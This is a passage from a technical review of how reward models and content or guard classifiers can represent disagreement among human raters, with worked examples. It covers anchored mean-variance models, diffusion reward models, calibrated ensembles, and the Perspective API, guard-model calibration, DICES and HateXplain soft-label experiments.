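Fang and colleagues fix the scale with an extra question about each response on its own. In effect, they ask whether its value exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, which one can think of as "acceptable" and "good". Under the bell-curve assumption, the share of raters whose value exceeds threshold k is

q_k = Φ((μ − τ_k) / s)

Two thresholds give two equations for two unknowns. If z_k is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share q_k, the solution is

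s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

With thresholds at −1 and 1, three responses might come out like this:

| Share above −1 | Share above 1 | z₁ | z₂ | Standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.841 | 0.159 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.691 | 0.309 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.977 | 0.500 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two responses have the same mean, but raters are more divided about the second, so fewer of its values fall between the thresholds. One threshold wouldn't be enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation, because a share of 0.841 above −1 fits a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and also a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2.

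The training loss is the sum of two cross-entropy terms. The first compares the predicted probability of preferring A with the share of raters who preferred A. The second, with a weight of 0.1 in the main experiments, covers whether each response falls below both thresholds, between them or above both. In a simulation with known means and deviations, the two-anchor model recovered both, while models trained only on preferences did not. It outperformed the plain mean-and-variance model even when 40% of the anchor labels were wrong.

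The simulated anchor labels came from the same distribution of values as the simulated votes, as the proof requires. Real preference datasets have no such labels, so Fang and colleagues got them from a Skywork reward model and two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The language models scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including factual correctness and clarity. A weighted sum gave each response a single score, and the thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores.

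A single score can't show whether raters disagreed. Suppose half the raters love a response and half hate it, and DeepSeek rates it average. Its anchor label is "between the thresholds", the same as for a response that everyone finds average. If the reward model learned to predict DeepSeek's labels perfectly, the anchor loss would favor a small deviation for both. Where the anchor loss leaves a large deviation, the cause is uncertainty about how DeepSeek would rate the response, which needn't match disagreement among people. The human votes still influence the deviations through the preference loss, but the proof no longer guarantees that they describe the raters.

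The labels also bring in outside knowledge of which responses are good. The Skywork model alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench. For the eight-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, adding anchors raised RewardBench accuracy from 78.3% to between 80.7% and 83.1%. Prediction of human preferences on PPE-P changed little, from 60.9% to between 60.5% and 61.3%. The model trained with DeepSeek Flash's labels scored slightly higher than Flash itself on both benchmarks, so the improvement isn't pure imitation. But the experiment doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same anchor labels, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the variance and how much from the extra labels.

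Fang and colleagues also discard every pair whose votes are evenly split, counting a tie as half a vote for each side. This removes pairs that everyone called a tie, but also the 2–2 splits, which are the clearest cases of divided raters in MultiPref.

### Ratings with two peaks

A mean and a deviation can't describe raters who split into two groups. Suppose half the raters place a response at −2 and half at 2. The shares above −1 and above 1 are then both 0.5, so z₁ − z₂ is zero and the formula for s divides by zero. If sampling error changed the shares to 0.52 and 0.48, the formula would give a deviation of about 20, although no rater is more than 2 from the mean.

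The failure is milder with ratings. If five raters give a response a 5 and five give it a 2, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. A bell curve with those values puts about half its probability between 2.5 and 4.5, where there are no ratings.

The simplest remedy is in the last row of the AUROC table. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to output a probability for each of the five possible ratings, again minimising KL divergence from the share of raters who gave each rating. This model can put half its probability on 2 and half on 5. It chooses between responses by comparing their average predicted ratings. Zhang and colleagues flag divisive responses by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. A response with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4 for those ratings scores 0.12, while one predicted to get only 3s scores 0.

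This model had the highest AUROC, at 0.648, even though its warning signal misses some obvious cases. For example, the signal would be zero for a response with half its ratings at 2 and half at 4. The model's accuracy was 2.4 points below that of the Bradley-Terry model, a gap small enough to be chance. The greater limitation is that it needs ratings of individual responses, so developers can't train it on a dataset of comparisons such as MultiPref.

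### Diffusion reward models

Wang and colleagues remove the fixed set of ratings as well. They borrow diffusion, a method best known for generating images out of random noise, and use it to generate scores. A language model that stays fixed throughout training first turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A much smaller network, with about 12 million parameters, then learns to clean up noisy scores for that text. In each training step, the software takes a known score r₀, draws random noise ε, and mixes them:

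r_t = √a_t · r₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here a_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise level t rises. The small network takes r_t, t and the text as input and predicts ε. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction.

To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and cleans it in ten steps. It does this 32 times from different starting noise, and the 32 results form the predicted distribution. This distribution can have two separate peaks. If raters gave 2s and 5s to similar responses, the network's best guess from pure noise is somewhere in the middle. But after a few steps, the half-cleaned score is a little nearer to one peak, and the remaining steps move it there. Some of the 32 runs end near 2 and others near 5.

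A five-way classifier can also represent two peaks on one rating scale, so diffusion isn't necessary for that. Diffusion has the advantage of working with continuous scores and with many qualities at once. Wang and colleagues trained their main model on 569,000 examples covering 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, with each example rated on only some of them.

They compared its predictions with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2, which range from 0 to 4. The baselines were the overall distribution of ratings, a bell curve, and a single predicted value. The first two were the same for every response. Lower distances mean that the predictions are closer to the actual ratings.

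| Prediction | Helpfulness, Wasserstein | Helpfulness, Manhattan | Correctness, Wasserstein | Correctness, Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.846 | 1.006 |
| Overall distribution of ratings | 1.030 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 0.994 |
| One bell curve for all responses | 1.032 | 1.054 | 1.024 | 1.052 |
| Single value per response | 1.032 | 1.407 | 0.995 | 1.386 |

For helpfulness, the diffusion model does better than all three baselines. For correctness, it does better than all three on Wasserstein distance, but slightly worse on Manhattan distance than the baseline that always predicts the overall distribution, and clearly worse on Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.251 against 0.224). It seems to place probability closer to the right ratings, but to match the share of raters who chose each rating no better than that baseline does.

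Part of every distance in the table comes from having so few raters. If a response's true split is 60/40 between two adjacent ratings and three people rate it, even a model that predicts that split exactly will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.46 from their ratings. The model's real error is therefore smaller than 0.907, though we can't calculate it from these figures.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether predictions had separate peaks more often when people disagreed more. For helpfulness, 37.6% of predictions had separate peaks when the human ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% when they were at least two points apart, and 63.2% when they included both low and high ratings. Separate peaks became more common with disagreement, but they are only a modestly useful signal of it because they appeared in more than a third of the low-disagreement cases and were absent from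 more than a third of the polarized ones.

It is also hard to know how often the raters themselves form two camps. Wang and colleagues found separated clusters in 28% of HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings and take this as evidence of structured disagreement. But with only a few raters per response, gaps between ratings are common even when opinion has a single peak. Suppose 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the population would choose each rating, from lowest to highest. Three raters drawn at random from that population would leave an unused rating between two of their answers 40% of the time.

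The spread may also reflect something other than disagreement between raters. A diffusion model doesn't need several ratings of the same response, because it can learn a spread from similar responses that received different ratings. If one of two similar responses contains a factual error that the fixed language model doesn't detect, the difference in their ratings will look like a difference of opinion.

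Second, the default settings favor accuracy over faithful sampling. A setting called guidance exaggerates the influence of the text. At 1, the model samples from the distribution it has learned. Wang and colleagues use 7 because it raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 57.6% to 65.6%. Using 100 cleaning steps instead of ten should follow the learned distribution more closely, but it lowered accuracy to 49.4%. The 32 samples produced at the best settings therefore aren't direct draws from what the model learned about raters.

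A second version of the model learns from comparisons, which contain no scores. Wang and colleagues therefore assign their own scores to the winner and loser, one point apart on either side of zero, and add a Bradley-Terry loss to keep the winner's score higher. The spread in this version reflects how often similar responses win and lose, on a scale the developers chose.

The diffusion model loses little or no accuracy. It averaged 66.2 across six benchmarks, against 62.3 for ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang and colleagues describe as having the same training data and underlying language model. About half of that lead comes from one benchmark, RMB, and ArmoRM was slightly ahead on RewardBench 2. A newer single-score model from Skywork, trained on other data, averaged 76.9, so better data can matter much more than a better output format. The diffusion model takes about 1.6 times as long as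 an ordinary reward model to score a response.

### Ensembles that vote like the raters

Each spread described so far applies to a single response. These spreads can show that people disagree about response A and about response B, but not whether the same people like both. An ensemble of reward functions does show this, because each member scores both responses. If A and B are near-copies of a divisive answer, one member can score both high and another both low.

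Halpern and colleagues train such ensembles to be pairwise calibrated, which means that the weighted share of members preferring A should match the share of raters who do. The training data need several votes per pair but no record of who cast them. Training proceeds in stages:

1. The first reward model learns from the raters' shares, using squared error.
2. For every pair, the software calculates the residual, which is the raters' share minus the ensemble's current share.
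3. A new reward model learns to make σ(r_A − r_B) as close as possible to the residual, again using squared error.
4. The software readjusts all the weights to minimise the error on the training data and returns to step 2.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, and the first member does too. The ensemble's share preferring A is then 1, so the residual is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The second member's σ can't go below 0, so the closest it can get to −0.4 is near 0, which means it prefers B. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the two members match the raters' 60/40 split exactly.

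The procedure is a heuristic and can mishandle pairs that need no correction. If all the raters and the first member prefer A, the residual is 0. Taken literally, step 3 then pushes the second member towards whichever response is listed second in the data. If the order is random, these pushes tend to cancel out, but they still don't teach the second member that A is better. Readjusting the weights in step 4 limits the damage.

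### How many members are enough?

Halpern and colleagues prove that, for any target error ε, some ensemble of 1/(4ε) members, rounded up, has an average squared error of at most ε. They prove this by drawing k raters at random and giving each one's reward function equal weight. On a pair where a share p of the population prefers A, the expected squared error of the sample's share is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). Since the average over random draws is at most 1/(4k), at least one draw must have an error that low. Seven members are enough for an error of 0.04, equivalent to being off by 0.2 on every pair, and 25 are enough for 0.01, equivalent to being off by 0.1.

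The proof shows that such an ensemble exists but gives no practical way to find it, because nobody has the raters' complete reward functions. A second theorem shows that finding a perfect ensemble is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always succeed unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is NP-hard even with a single prompt, a finite list of responses and exact shares for every pair, although a perfect ensemble of manageable size always exists in that setting (at most 46 members for ten responses).

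The difficulty is making the preferences for different pairs compatible with one another. A population of consistent raters can't have 70% preferring A to B, 70% preferring B to C and 70% preferring C to A, because each rater can hold at most two of those three preferences, so the shares can't total more than 200%. Compatibility is easy to check for three responses but intractable for many. The theorem concerns perfect calibration in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good approximations on ordinary data.

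A calibrated ensemble might have to include extreme views. A third theorem limits the total weight of these outliers and shows that they can be removed with some loss of calibration, but it guarantees very little at realistic levels of disagreement. Raters in MultiPref agree with the majority only 63% of the time on average, so even the best reward function disagrees with them at least 37% of the time. With a calibration error of 0.01, a reward function would have to disagree with raters more than 104% of the time to count as an outlier under the theorem, which is impossible.

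### What the ensembles achieved

Halpern and colleagues trained eight-member ensembles on four datasets, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared the ensembles' calibration error on new prompts with the lowest error possible for a single reward function that always matched the majority. Two to four members were enough to get below that error, and the improvement tapered off at around six.

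An ensemble can have a lower squared error than the best single reward function without having learned anything about people. For example, an ensemble that gives equal weight to any reward function and its exact opposite predicts an even split on every pair. If a share p of raters side with the majority on a pair, this ensemble's squared error is (p − 0.5)², while the best single function's is (1 − p)². The first minus the second is p − 0.75, so the ensemble has the lower average error whenever the average majority share is below 75%.

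| Dataset | Average votes per pair | Average majority share | Error of the useless ensemble compared with the best single function |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4.0 | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 10 | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit TL;DR | 7.6 | 84% | 0.09 higher |

Beating the single function on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 therefore doesn't show that an ensemble has learned where people disagree. The result on Reddit TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries, is better evidence. PersonalLLM is a weaker test of human disagreement because its ten "raters" are reward models.

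The probabilities of a Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels, which pairwise calibration ignores, would have been a harder rival.

Halpern and colleagues had the members of each ensemble rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. They found that the rankings varied considerably between members, though less in the Reddit ensemble.

### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Data needed | What it recovers | Accuracy compared with a single-score model |
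|---|---|---|---|
| Single score with soft labels | Several votes per pair | The average preference | Higher or lower than with majority labels, depending on model size |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues | Several votes per pair, with ties and strength of preference | The typical value and a spread with one peak | Equal |
| Mean and variance with anchors, Fang and colleagues | Votes, plus labels for whether each response passes two thresholds | The same on a fixed scale, provided the labels reflect the raters | Higher on RewardBench, with help from other models' labels |
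| Five-point ratings, Zhang and colleagues | Several ratings per response | A distribution of any shape over five ratings | 2.4 points lower |
| Diffusion, Wang and colleagues | Many rated responses, or comparisons with invented scores | A distribution of any shape over many qualities | 3.9 points higher on average |
| Ensemble, Halpern and colleagues | Several votes per pair | The share preferring each response, and which preferences go together | Not measured, since the aim is to match the split |

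The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they suggest that a reward model can represent disagreement without becoming worse at choosing the better response.

The mean-and-variance results suggest that developers who are still collecting data could start with an inexpensive change: letting raters mark ties and say how strong their preference is. On MultiPref, the model that used those answers was more accurate and detected disagreement better than the one that used only the winner. If raters score individual responses, the developer can use the five-point model, which detected disagreement best on HelpSteer2 and is much simpler than diffusion. An ensemble makes more sense when the developer wants several coherent sets of preferences, for example to train a separate language model on each. It takes the most compute, because each member is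 trained separately.

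## Do content classifiers' scores follow the split among raters?

A content classifier can reflect a split among raters more easily than a reward model can. It scores each text separately, so the scores for different texts don't have to be consistent with one another, and each could be the share of raters who would apply the label. Most developers train classifiers on hard labels instead. The resulting score still lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to mistake for a share of raters.

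### Three meanings of a score

A toxicity score can express any of these:

- the classifier's confidence that "toxic" is the one right answer
- the share of people who would call the text toxic
- how severe the toxicity is

Suppose 60% of all readers would call the potholes comment toxic. If a classifier's score is meant to give the probability that a majority of 101 raters would call the comment toxic, it should be 0.98, because a panel of that size nearly always sides with the larger group. If the score is meant to give the share of readers who would call it toxic, it should be 0.6. If it is meant to measure severity, it should be perhaps 0.2, because most people would rate a jibe about potholes far below a death threat. A site that hides comments scoring above 0.7 would hide this one only if it used the first kind of score.

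Measuring severity also requires asking raters a different question. In a contest run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that works on online abuse, expert raters saw two comments at a time and marked the more harmful one. Contestants had to rank comments in the same order as the raters. The contest text, *Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments*, warns that people often choose at random when neither comment is toxic, so a scale built from these choices is probably least reliable at the mild end.

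### Civil Comments and the Perspective API

Jigsaw's Perspective API is the best-known classifier whose developer defined the score as a share of people. This free service, launched in 2017, scores comments for toxicity. Its website, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. According to documentation quoted by a GitHub user, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that eight out of ten people would find it toxic.

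The Civil Comments dataset also publishes the fraction of raters who gave a positive answer for each comment. The Civil Comments platform released about 1.8 million comments when it closed in 2017, and Jigsaw had people rate them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) lists the raters' options as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports ten raters per comment, with more than 100 for some, while VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports three to ten for most comments.

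Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the service's score does not correspond to agreement among raters, severity or prevalence. One reason they give is that Jigsaw normalised the scores to a set of comments in which half are toxic, whereas few comments on a real site are. The proportion matters because it affects how likely a comment with a given phrase is to be toxic. Suppose a forum has 100 toxic comments and 900 harmless ones, and a phrase appears in 10 of the toxic ones and 30 of the harmless ones. A comment with the phrase then has a 25% chance of being toxic. If the forum had as many toxic comments as harmless ones, 900 of each, and the phrase appeared in the same share of the toxic ones as before, 90 of them would contain it and the chance would be 75%.

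Raters also answered a broader question than Jigsaw's public definition implies. The definition covers comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions let raters apply the label for either reason alone. The "eight out of ten people" would then be people using the looser definition.

These objections show that a score of 0.8 can't be assumed to mean eight out of ten people. The score could still put texts in nearly the same order as the share of raters does, even if the two numbers differ. Hartmann and colleagues base their denial on how Jigsaw built the score and on general research on classifiers, not on a comparison of scores with votes.

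Better evidence of a mismatch comes from Jigsaw's updates to the model, often made without notice. Hartmann and colleagues report a 2023 study in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings used to test language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which reduced the number labeled toxic by 49%. The texts were the same, and public opinion is unlikely to have moved that far, so at least one version's scores must have been far from the share of readers who would object.

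The share of readers who flag a comment also depends on who the readers are. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment. In *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) found an alpha of only 0.136 for agreement on toxicity among the original Civil Comments raters. The alpha may be low partly because only 8% of the comments count as toxic, which tends to lower chance-corrected statistics. But experts also disagreed on a set of 50 comments, with an alpha of 0.269 for six raters with at least five years' experience of subjective labeling and 0.400 for four raters with one year.

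Researchers often discard the share even when the data contain it. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) labels every comment with a value of 0.5 or more "toxic" and the rest "non-toxic". Hartmann and colleagues found that users of Perspective also applied cut-offs, often choosing one for each study without reporting it.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can still compare these scores with rater shares in datasets that contain both, but they won't be able to score new borderline comments after the shutdown.

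### How confident are guard models?

Most recent guard models are language models that read a prompt or response and write "safe" or "unsafe". One can calculate a probability by applying the logistic function to the difference between the model's raw scores for the two words. As with a reward model's margins, training on hard labels makes this difference large, so the probability reflects the model's confidence in one right answer.

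*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. On one set of prompts, three of the four models whose confidence was plotted made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. A single model's ECE also varied greatly between benchmarks. WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

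These errors are measured against one label per item, so they don't directly show how far the scores are from the split among raters. If the labels are majority votes, however, the errors limit how closely the scores can match the split. Suppose a guard is 95% confident in its answers on a group of items and matches the majority on 80% of them. The raters' average support for its answers is highest if they are unanimous where it matches the majority and evenly divided where it doesn't. That average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the guard is overconfident relative to the split by at least 5 points. If it were 85% confident with the same accuracy, its average confidence could equal the raters' average support. Overconfidence about the majority label therefore suggests overconfidence about the split but doesn't always prove it.

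A high ECE doesn't always mean overconfidence either. On a set of prompts designed to get past safety measures, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% and an F1 of 92.8%. F1 is a measure of accuracy that ignores correctly passed safe items:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors)

Here hits are harmful items the guard flags, and errors are harmful items it misses plus safe items it flags. With an F1 of 92.8%, the guard can be wrong on at most 13.4% of items. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, so if both figures describe the same answers, more than 21 of the 35 points must come from prompts on which WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied. WildGuard was therefore often correct but unsure, and we can't tell from these labels whether human raters were unsure about the same prompts.

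### Classifiers that disagree with each other

Classifiers often label the same text differently. A "noise audit" measures how much a decision depends on who makes it. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) ran one on nine classifiers, using three million YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Agreement among the classifiers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was between 0.22 and 0.27, depending on the channel.

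Nearly half of the comments received no flags from the nine classifiers, and only 0.03% received flags from all nine. About 17.5% received a flag from exactly one classifier, so whether a site removed such a comment would depend on whether it used that classifier. Another 10.1% received four or five flags, and two classifiers drawn at random would disagree about such a comment 56% of the time.

Much of this disagreement has a known cause, although it looks a lot like disagreement among people. The researchers trained eight of the classifiers, each on a different dataset, and converted all the labels to "offensive" or "not offensive". Because the datasets covered different things, such as hate speech and aggression, the classifiers learned different criteria. A 4–5 split among the classifiers may show that a comment is offensive but not hateful, which people could all agree on.

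Newer guard models also disagree with one another. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 label each request and response in *SafeAtlas-VL*, a dataset of images with requests and responses about them, and report that the guards "frequently reach different safety decisions". However, Qwen3Guard takes only text as input, so when a harmless-looking question accompanies a dangerous image, it may disagree with the other two simply because it doesn't receive the image.

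Wang, Zhu and colleagues use disagreement among the guards to sort items into five levels, from "safe core", where the guards agree that an item is safe, through "boundary uncertain" to "unsafe core". Three people then compared pairs of items and said which was riskier or called it a tie.

| Distance between the two items | Guards' higher level judged riskier | Tie | Guards' lower level judged riskier |
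|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

The levels clearly contain information about how people see risk, but they are based on agreement among guards, whereas the people were comparing severity. A mild insult that all three guards flag belongs in "unsafe core", while a far more dangerous request that only some of them flag belongs in a lower level. Wang, Zhu and colleagues nevertheless train a new guard on these levels and describe its continuous score as a measure of risk severity. Neither the levels nor the comparisons show what share of people would call an item unsafe.

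### Relabeling prompts near the boundary

Developers usually count a guard's answer as an error when it differs from the label. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tested what such errors mean near the boundary between safe and harmful. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix, a large collection of prompts labeled safe or harmful, and applied them to the rest. From these, they selected prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65.

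An appendix describes these as prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified, but the selection procedure doesn't check for mistakes. If the classifiers' probabilities are well calibrated, nearly half of their answers in this range will conflict with the existing labels, so the appendix's description may not differ much from the actual selection in practice.

Six students wrote down what the user seemed to want from each prompt and rated the prompt "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" or "completely harmful". The scale records how sure the rater is, not how severe the harm is. For example, one prompt rated "completely harmful" asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back, which is clearly harmful but only in a minor way.

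Ferrao and colleagues reduced the four points to two, safe and harmful, for training. They justify this by noting that most disagreements were between neighboring categories rather than across the boundary between safe and harmful, but "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbors on opposite sides of that boundary. On the 225 prompts with more than one rater, Cohen's kappa for the two-way labels was 0.55. If the students called about half the prompts harmful, this means that two students gave opposite labels about 22% of the time.

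The students' labels differed from the existing ones on 27.5% of prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. If the original labels had come from another student in the group, about 22% would still have changed. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from overlapping but different sets of prompts, but it suggests that most of the changes reflect ordinary disagreement between raters rather than errors in the original labels.

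Ferrao and colleagues then trained the same model on each set of labels. With the students' labels, its mean F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the students' descriptions of the users' intentions raised it to 0.822. The researchers conclude that the new labels are a stronger training signal. But the first gain is small enough to be chance. The study gives no margin of error for it, but the margins for two other models' averages are about ±0.012.

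Correcting the old labels helped less than one would expect if they had been plain mistakes on a quarter of the prompts. The result fits better with prompts for which either label is defensible, although the benchmarks may also contain too few such prompts to show a larger effect. Some of a guard's "errors" near the boundary are probably cases where its label matched that of a different reasonable rater. The study may understate how common such cases are, since the researchers removed 11% of the ratings, mainly because students had flagged prompts as too ambiguous to rate or for similar reasons.

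### What DICES makes possible

Testing whether a guard's score follows the split among raters requires many raters per item. Ferrao and colleagues had only one rater for 1,050 of their 1,275 prompts. DICES, the set of chatbot conversations in which Oesterling and colleagues looked for raters' hidden rules, has far more. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe its two parts in *DICES Dataset*. One has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 raters each, from the United States and India. In the other, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations, and 104 of these raters remained after quality checks. If 60% of the wider population would call a conversation unsafe, the share among 104 randomly drawn raters will usually be within 9 percentage points of that.

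The smaller part also has data for each of the three things a score could mean. A safety expert labeled every conversation, and that label can serve as the one right answer. The 104 raters' judgments give the share who call each conversation unsafe. Other experts graded the degree of harm as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme, which measures severity. A researcher could run a guard on all 350 conversations and see which of the three its scores follow. The most informative comparison would be among conversations with the same degree of harm. If the guard follows the split among raters, it should still give higher scores to the conversations that more raters call unsafe.

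Such a test would have to allow for "unsafe" ratings given for reasons the guard doesn't screen for. Raters could mark a conversation as unsafe because the chatbot took a political side or promoted a brand, and a guard that screens for weapons and hate speech would be right to ignore both. Raters could also answer "unsure", and counting those answers as "safe" would lower the share of "unsafe" ratings. The quality checks removed raters who gave every conversation the same label, probably including some careless people but perhaps also some very lenient or very strict ones. Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters to balance age and ethnic groups, so the split among them doesn't represent the American public's.

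The guard-model studies described above don't compare guards' scores with the split among raters. Liu, Huang and colleagues used single labels, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared guards with each other, so their results can't show whether a current guard gives about 0.6 to a conversation that 60% of people would call unsafe, or whether its uncertain cases are the ones people disagree about.

### Asking a language model to predict the split

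A developer could also ask a general-purpose language model how many people would find a comment toxic. This is a different task from judging the comment, and a model could label a comment with high confidence while correctly predicting that 40% of readers would disagree with the label.

In 2023, Weerasooriya and colleagues had about 20 people rate each of 2,310 posts, with at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents per post. Each rater said whether the post offended them and whether it would offend people in the other two groups. The researchers also asked ChatGPT the same questions, and concluded that neither people nor ChatGPT could predict how other groups would respond. In one example, Republican raters expected independents to share their anger at a comment that called for Trump to be imprisoned, but the independents were not offended.

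The task was to predict each group's verdict. This is harder than predicting the overall split in that errors about different groups can cancel out in the overall split, but easier in that a verdict is only yes or no. Guerdan and colleagues' test of five commercial models as toxicity judges is closer to this question because it compared the models with how raters split on Civil Comments. But which model did best depended on the measure of distance, so the test doesn't establish that any of them predicts splits well.

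Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In the comparison by Ferrao and colleagues, this made little difference to accuracy on hard labels. Three guards that reason first had average F1 scores between 0.804 and 0.809, and WildGuard, which answers directly, scored 0.804. These scores only measure whether a guard picks the labeled side, so they don't show whether reasoning helps or hurts in predicting how raters split.

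A developer who reads the split among raters from the probability of the final word may get a misleading estimate. Once a model has written a paragraph concluding that the potholes comment insults the voters, it will almost certainly write "toxic" next, even if it would have argued the opposite on a second attempt. Running the model many times and counting its answers would capture some of that variation, and asking it to estimate the percentage of raters who would call the comment toxic would avoid the problem. The 2023 experiment predates these reasoning models, so it can't show which method works best. A fair test would give one model the same comments with and without reasoning and compare its predictions with the votes of a large panel.

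## Does training a classifier on split labels keep the boundary graded?

A developer who has kept the raters' individual votes can train a classifier on them instead of on one hard label per item. The evidence so far suggests that this brings the classifier's probabilities closer to the share of raters who chose each label. It rarely changes which label the classifier picks. Few experiments have looked at borderline items separately.

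### Five ways to train on one post

Suppose three raters label a post as hateful, offensive or normal, and two choose hateful while one chooses offensive. A developer can turn these votes into a training target in at least five ways.

- Majority label: the target is "hateful", and the loss is the cross-entropy −ln q, where q is the probability the classifier gives to "hateful". The loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so the vote for "offensive" has no effect.
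- Soft label: the target is 0.67 hateful, 0.33 offensive and 0 normal, and the loss is the KL divergence between these shares and the classifier's probabilities. It is 0 when the two match and 0.91 if the classifier gives "hateful" 0.99 and "offensive" 0.01.
- One head per rater: a shared network reads the text and passes the result to a separate output layer, or head, for each rater. Each vote trains only the head of the rater who cast it. For a new post, the software usually averages the probabilities from all the heads.
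- A predicted jury: the classifier learns to predict how a given rater would answer, and the developer chooses whose answers count. For instance, half the jury could come from the group that the post insults. Gordon and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 as "jury learning".
- A middle class: the developer adds a label such as "disputed" and gives it to this post. The classifier's probability for "disputed" is then its confidence that the post is disputed, and the target no longer records which side had more votes.

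A soft label based on only three votes is coarse. *Yor-Sarc* (Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov, 2026) notes that when three people mark a Yorùbá text as sarcastic or not, its label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A text that 60% of people would call sarcastic will often get the same label as one that 80% would.

The coarseness matters less when the training data contain many similar posts, because their soft labels average out to the population's shares. But, as with reward models, the majority labels of three-person panels average out to only somewhat more extreme shares. A classifier that generalises well from three votes per post should therefore learn similar probabilities from soft or majority labels. Soft labels help more when each post has many votes or when the classifier memorises individual posts.

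### The HateXplain experiment

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared three of these targets on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labeled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowd workers. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first learned from majority labels, the second learned from soft labels, and the third had a separate head for each of the 106 raters with at least 50 training posts.

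The reported size of the test set is 1,892 posts, but the reported counts for the three labels add up to 1,924. Raters disagreed on 950 test posts. On 405 of these, the votes were split between only "hateful" and "offensive". These are the boundary posts in the table. Accuracy means agreement with the majority label.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
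| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on hate/offensive boundary posts | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with a hateful majority | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with an offensive majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

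The overall figures are almost identical and do not show the problem with disputed posts. On boundary posts, soft labels gained one percentage point over majority labels, or about four posts, which is well within chance variation. The separate heads did worse on boundary posts than either.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to the training method recovers accuracy on the boundary, and that developers should change how they collect labels, for instance by asking for a harm rating from 1 to 5. But agreement with a majority of three is a poor test on these posts. Suppose a share p of the population prefers the more popular of two labels. If three raters happen to split 2–1, the chance that the two are on the more popular side is

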